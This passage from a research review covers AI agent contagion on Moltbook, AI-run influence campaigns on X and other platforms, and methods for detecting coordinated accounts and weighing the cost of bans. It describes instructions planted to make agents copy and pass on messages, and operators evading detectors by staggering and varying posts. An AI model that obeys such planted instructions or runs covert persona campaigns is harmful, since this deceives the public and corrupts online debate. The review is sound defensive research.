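Researchers could also compare exposed agents with unexposed ones that are equally active in the same community on the same day, but the archive doesn't record what an agent read, so exposure has to be guessed from replies. An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could invent a phrase that no model or instruction file contains, show it to randomly chosen agents, and count how many of them, and of the agents they talk to, later use it. Yee and Sharma describe their findings as associations, not causes,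 and report no such comparison.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether commenting on a post changed the topics an agent wrote about. For each comment, they measured whether the agent's next 20 posts were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change was about zero, and the results for the commented-on posts and the random ones largely overlapped. Shuffling the votes on an agent's posts made no difference either, so agents did not seem to write more of what had been popular. An average over 20 posts could miss a single borrowed phrase, but the result is hard to reconcile with strong and lasting influence.

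### Hostility, objections and instructions

*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, found more influence within a conversation. Early hostile posts in a thread made later replies more hostile, and agents objected when others broke a community's norms. These findings can both be right, because an agent can see the thread when it replies, but by the next session it may have kept only what it saved to a file. The objections seem to be a weak form of moderation, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had any downvotes.

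Instructions are a more direct test of contagion, because an agent that carries out an unusual request probably didn't think of it on its own. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas designed to urge each agent to pass them on, using chains of agents that kept only their files between conversations. Some ideas survived ten steps. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Many ideas changed along the way but spread just as well, so a search for fixed phrases would have missed real contagion.

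Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a campaign on Moltbook in which bots asked agents to copy a message. Some agents did, but the message did not spread further from them, and it disappeared when the bots stopped. In the terms used for the election stories, R was below 1.

### What carries over to human platforms

Moltbook provides better evidence about operators than about audiences. Ning Li found four accounts that had written 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Each account's comments were less alike than those of an ordinary account, so a detector that looked for repetitive text would have missed them. A detector that looked at timing would have caught them, at least until the operator staggered the posts, as in the Telegram tests.

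Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the effects of the site's rules by comparing activity before and after six changes to the instruction files. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in their checklist. Only the limits that a server enforces would carry over to a platform like X, because an operator account there follows its operator's instructions and would not need to download the platform's.

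Moltbook's agents are a poor substitute for a human audience, as were the simulated users in the simulations where LLMs played both operators and users. 91.4% of Moltbook authors never returned to their own threads and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so a campaign's success or failure there would be weak evidence of how human readers would respond.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity on Moltbook is spread as unevenly as in human communities and that attention to posts fades in a similar way. But upvotes relate to the size of a discussion differently than they do in human communities.

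## AI-run accounts on real platforms and their response to moderation

Unlike Moltbook's agents, which are open about being agents, the accounts that operators run on platforms built for people pretend to be human, so researchers can study only the ones that someone has detected. Most of the information about them comes from platforms, governments or the operators themselves, who all have an interest in how these accounts are portrayed.

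### A ChatGPT botnet in 2023

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen images, replied to and retweeted one another, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, and spread harmful comments. Their coordination was detectable, but the best classifiers of the time could not distinguish their text from that of human accounts.

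*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) notes, citing Yang and Menczer, that LLM-run accounts sometimes revealed themselves with phrases such as "as an AI language model". A model writes such a phrase when it refuses a request, and the account posts it if nobody checks the output. Searching for these phrases finds careless operators but misses those who filter them out or use a model that doesn't refuse, so a botnet found this way gives little idea of how many others existed.

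### Agents from China, Iran and Israel

Later campaigns used AI for more of the work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) summarises a report by the research group Citizen Lab on more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Israel probably ran them, and their activity partly followed its military campaign of June 2025. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which appeared to use generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

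Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in The New York Times on 18 September 2026 that operators had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models, and that these agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The table separates the main claims by their basis, using the reprint *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026).

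| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents handled every stage of the campaigns | Unnamed US officials |
| Iran and China backed two of the campaigns | Unnamed officials and researchers |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans had nearly 80,000 followers | Unnamed officials and researchers |
| Agents of IntelEye, an Israeli company, created thousands of accounts that discussed Israel's election | An unnamed US official |
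| IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research, and about 1,000 worked | Its co-founder, by name |

The last two rows conflict on how much it costs an operator to replace banned accounts, which matters for simulations. If agents can open thousands of accounts by themselves, replacements cost very little. But if the company had to buy accounts and only one in ten worked, each working account cost ten times the purchase price. The co-founder also said that the agents' comments had little success, which fits the officials' description of the campaigns as crude, although a company accused of manipulation has reason to play down its results.

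The follower count is also hard to interpret because one person may follow several of the accounts and some followers may be bots. Even if all 80,000 were different Americans on X, they would make up about 0.1% of the 80 million or so US users that Karami and colleagues cite. Converting the follower count into an infiltration rate for SimSoM would also require the number of operator accounts.

Meta reported in August that it had found Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI, but gave no details. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to do, but when an operator downloads a model and runs it on private hardware, nobody else can see the requests.

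### 200,000 accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the US debate about AI and energy. Zhang (2026) points out in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X did not say what the other 99.9% of the accounts were doing.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports an outside check by Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University. Linvill took an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots and searched for it in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts.

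This is good evidence for those 59 accounts, but the other 140 or so may have used different hashtags. Some of the posts contained AI-generated cartoons, but that doesn't establish that an LLM ran the accounts.

Account farms of this size existed before ChatGPT. In 2019, Twitter identified 936 accounts at the centre of a Chinese state campaign against protesters in Hong Kong, along with a spam network of about 200,000 accounts. In 2020, it disclosed 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them. Zhang quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who said in January 2026 that China's government had five to ten million accounts registered before X restricted sign-ups. If he is right, a platform that banned 200,000 of them a month would need more than two years to ban even five million. A simulation of bans should therefore include the operator's stock of unused accounts.

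Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a contractor's analysis, gives much lower numbers. It counts between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for each of Russia and China. Those counts did not increase greatly between 2024 and 2026, while the number of posts halved. The company infers that operators use AI to improve their posts rather than to post more. But it counts only accounts it recognised as inauthentic, so it would miss growth among more convincing ones.

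### What would count as evidence of a swarm

The *Science* article warned of swarms that need little human oversight. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, whose co-authors include that article's lead author, stated that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This is consistent with the report in The New York Times, which described hundreds of agents in crude campaigns and relied mostly on unnamed sources.

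The paper's definition of a swarm can also be used as a list of signs to look for: several agents, coordination, lasting identities, adaptation, and a division of tasks with little human direction.

The first level of its four-level scale covers people who use AI to write or translate posts. At the second level, people direct a set of distinct synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets on their own with less supervision, and at the fourth they also change their intermediate goals. The 2023 botnet probably belongs at the second level, since coordination alone doesn't move a network to a higher level. The campaigns reported in The New York Times would reach the third if the officials' account is right and the agents adapted to responses.

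Outsiders can establish the first three properties from public posts. Adaptation is harder to prove, but a platform could test for it by suspending a random half of a network it has found and watching the rest. If the remaining accounts took over the suspended accounts' tasks within seconds, at any hour, a person was probably not directing them. A simple script could do the same, so the test would need to include situations that a script's author would not have anticipated.

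The most direct evidence would be an operation's internal logs, showing what messages the agents exchanged and when people intervened. A leak or a seized server could supply these logs. The GoLaxy documents provide some inside evidence, but they describe a system, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

The paper predicts that mixed campaigns will come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and models supplying volume and variety. It cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility. Mixed campaigns are difficult to moderate because an account is not fake when a real person uses it to post machine-written text under their own name.

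### Ten years of moderation on Twitter

Karami and colleagues examined how bots and people responded to Twitter's real measures against misinformation. They collected 268,280 English-language posts from US users between 2011 and 2021 related to 81 false claims about cancer, such as that marijuana cures it. One researcher labelled 2,000 of the posts by hand to train a classifier, which was about 80% accurate. It classified 68% of the posts as supporting the false claims, and these came from 96,836 accounts.

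The researchers identified bots with Botometer, a program that scores an account from 1 (probably human) to 5 (probably a bot) using more than 1,000 features, including its followers, wording and timing. Studies disagree about what score should count as a bot, so the researchers tried every cut-off from 2.5 to 4 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results. By this method, bots made up 48.5% of the accounts and produced 59.1% of the activity. Their share of accounts is higher than the 0.86% to 45% the paper cites from other studies, so some of the "bots" may have been people.

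They then estimated how monthly numbers changed after each kind of measure began, allowing for trends and seasons.

| Measure | Start | Number of bots | Bot activity | Number and activity of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of posts and accounts | February 2017 | 84% lower | 98% lower | No significant change |
| Reduced visibility | June 2018 | 87% lower | 86% lower | No significant change |
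| Labels and other information | September 2020 | 72% lower | No significant change | No significant change |

The estimates are very uncertain. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% interval for the effect of labels on the number of bots runs from a 4% to a 92% fall. For the effect of removal on the number of people, it runs from a fall of about half to an almost sixfold rise, so removal may have deterred many people. A rough comparison of the estimates supports the conclusion that bots responded more than people to removal and reduced visibility, but does not support the same conclusion for labels.

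The paper describes the effects on bots as lasting for years, but its model does not test whether they faded, because it represents each measure as a single permanent step. A sharp fall that partly reversed could produce the same estimate as a smaller, lasting one. The data cover almost five years after removal began, three and a half years after reduced visibility and about 15 months after labels. The later measures began while the earlier ones were still in force, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

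The effects are also large enough to doubt. The three estimates for each group appear to come from one model. If so, they multiply, and fewer than one bot in 100 would have remained after September 2020. Some operators may instead have learned to evade Botometer, so that their accounts were counted as human. This would exaggerate the fall among bots and could hide a fall among people.

A third of the accounts also had no score, including the 14.2% that Twitter had suspended, which removal affected most directly. Leaving these accounts out could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether they were active mainly before or after February 2017. The study also has no comparison group, such as a similar platform without the measures, although Google searches for "cancer" stayed steady.

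The researchers stress that their data predate ChatGPT. The results are therefore weak evidence about LLM-run accounts, which can vary their wording and timing, but they do support modelling operators separately from users. When Karami and colleagues combined the two groups, removal appeared to reduce the number of accounts overall. Fitting one response to everybody would have attributed to people a change that occurred among bots.

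### Detecting campaigns instead of single posts

Detectors of machine-written text usually judge one post at a time, which works badly when such posts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of LLM-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. In a sample where half of the posts come from LLMs, 98% of its flags are correct. On a platform where 1% of posts come from LLMs, every 100,000 posts produce flags on 800 LLM posts and 1,980 human ones, so only 29% of the flags are correct.

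*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines a detector's results for individual posts by user, period and topic to find small campaigns. To test this, Grimme inserted campaign messages written by GPT into real streams of posts. The best detector of single messages was based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and combining its results revealed clear patterns of the inserted campaigns.

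Combining an account's posts helps distinguish people from LLM-run accounts. With the error rates above, a person who writes 20 posts has about a one in 26,000 chance of receiving five or more flags, while an LLM-run account would receive 16 on average. These figures assume that errors are independent, but someone who uses an LLM to translate or polish every post could receive 20 flags without belonging to a campaign. An account that posts only three times, like those Linvill found, cannot receive five flags, so a detector also has to combine posts across accounts.

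Grimme also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. That finding is less certain than the test with inserted messages, because nobody knows which of the real posts an LLM wrote. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) reports that 87–97% of a similar detector's flags were correct on about 2,000 test samples from several platforms. The detector was tuned to flag fewer legitimate users, which meant missing more machine-written text. The share of correct flags would be lower on a platform where machine-written posts were rarer than in the test.

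### How much coordinated accounts add to a cascade

Finding a campaign does not show whether it spread anything. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) use two methods to measure this after the event.

The first method counts how many ordinary accounts reshared a post directly from a coordinated one. It then divides that count by the highest count the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from any positions in the cascade. For example, if accounts B and C reshare a post by A, and three more accounts reshare it from C, the highest possible count for a single coordinated account is three, in C's position. The account would therefore score one in C's position, two thirds in A's and zero in B's.

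The researchers applied this to 4,116 Twitter cascades from the 2019 UK election. Scores were high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts, and settled at around 10% in larger ones. This suggests the coordinated accounts were inefficient, but does not mean they caused 10% of the spread. The cascade test also has no comparison with randomly chosen accounts, so ordinary users might score just as low.

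The second method does include such a comparison. It simulates simple contagion on retweet networks from state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified, starting from the operators' accounts. Each share has a 30% chance of passing along each link. The researchers repeat the simulation with the same number of seeds at random positions and at the most central ones.

In most Iranian campaigns and in Ecuador's, the operators' positions reached more accounts than the central positions did. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse. The number of operator accounts explained little of the difference (a correlation of 0.14 across the networks), so the accounts' positions probably mattered more. The three strategies ranked largely the same at other probabilities of sharing.

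These results measure how far a post could travel from those positions in a simulation, rather than how far posts actually travelled. The simulation treats every link as equally persuasive, whoever is posting. The data cover only the operators' own activity and a control group chosen for using the same hashtags, which may make the operators look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole.

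When the researchers built cascades from the retweet networks and applied the first method to them, most scored highly. The contrast with the UK election therefore seems to come from the data. The UK accounts may have been less effective, or the labels may have been wrong. A program had picked those accounts for behaving alike, so they could include genuine activists.

### From a wrong label to a wrong simulation

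A researcher who wants to simulate operators and users realistically has to measure how each group behaves, which requires labelling accounts as one or the other. Suppose a platform has 500 operators, who share a campaign's posts 50% of the time, and 9,500 genuine users, who share them 2% of the time. A detector that catches 80% of the operators and wrongly flags 2% of the users will flag 590 accounts, of which 190 are genuine users, and leave 100 operators among the supposed users.

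| | True value | Value measured from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' sharing rate | 50% | 35% |
| Users' sharing rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Total posts per initial post | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The last row uses the earlier formula 1/(1 − R) and assumes that each post reaches 30 users. The small error in the users' rate makes the average cascade about 60% larger because it applies again at every step. Because the simulated operators share too little and the simulated users share too much, a researcher might conclude that users spread the campaign mostly by themselves and that banning operators would achieve little.

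Better detectors reduce these errors but will still tend to miss operators who stagger posts and vary the wording, so a simulation based on labelled accounts will over-represent clumsier operators. If the detector looks for accounts that behave alike, the simulated accounts will also behave alike, and testing the same detector in that simulation would overstate its accuracy.

Di Marco and colleagues' second set of labels avoids some of this because it comes from Twitter, which can see information that outsiders cannot, but it covers only the campaigns that Twitter found and chose to release. Researchers can test how much label errors matter by running a simulation at several plausible error rates. If the best defence changes between runs, the labels are not accurate enough to choose one.

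### What false positives cost

In the example, a platform that banned every flagged account would remove 400 operators and 190 people. Those people would lose their contacts and audience and could no longer take part in the debate. A simulation that measures only how many posts disappear would count their lost posts as a success of the ban, so simulations should report genuine posts lost separately from operator posts prevented.

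Whether such a ban is worthwhile depends on how the platform weighs banning a person by mistake against missing an operator. If banning one person by mistake does five times as much harm as banning one operator does good, the ban is worthwhile only when at least five in six flagged accounts are operators. In the example, only about two thirds are, so reducing the accounts' reach or having people review them would again be safer. The harm may also fall unevenly, since the detector in the Telegram tests flagged some political perspectives more than others.

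Early bans make this choice harder. X appears to have suspended the accounts Linvill found before they could gain an audience. If banned accounts are easy to replace, bans work best at that stage, but two or three posts reveal very little about an account's purpose. A platform may be able to rely instead on sign-up records, such as those showing that many accounts share one device. Outsiders cannot see those records, so they cannot check how many of the suspended accounts belonged to real people.
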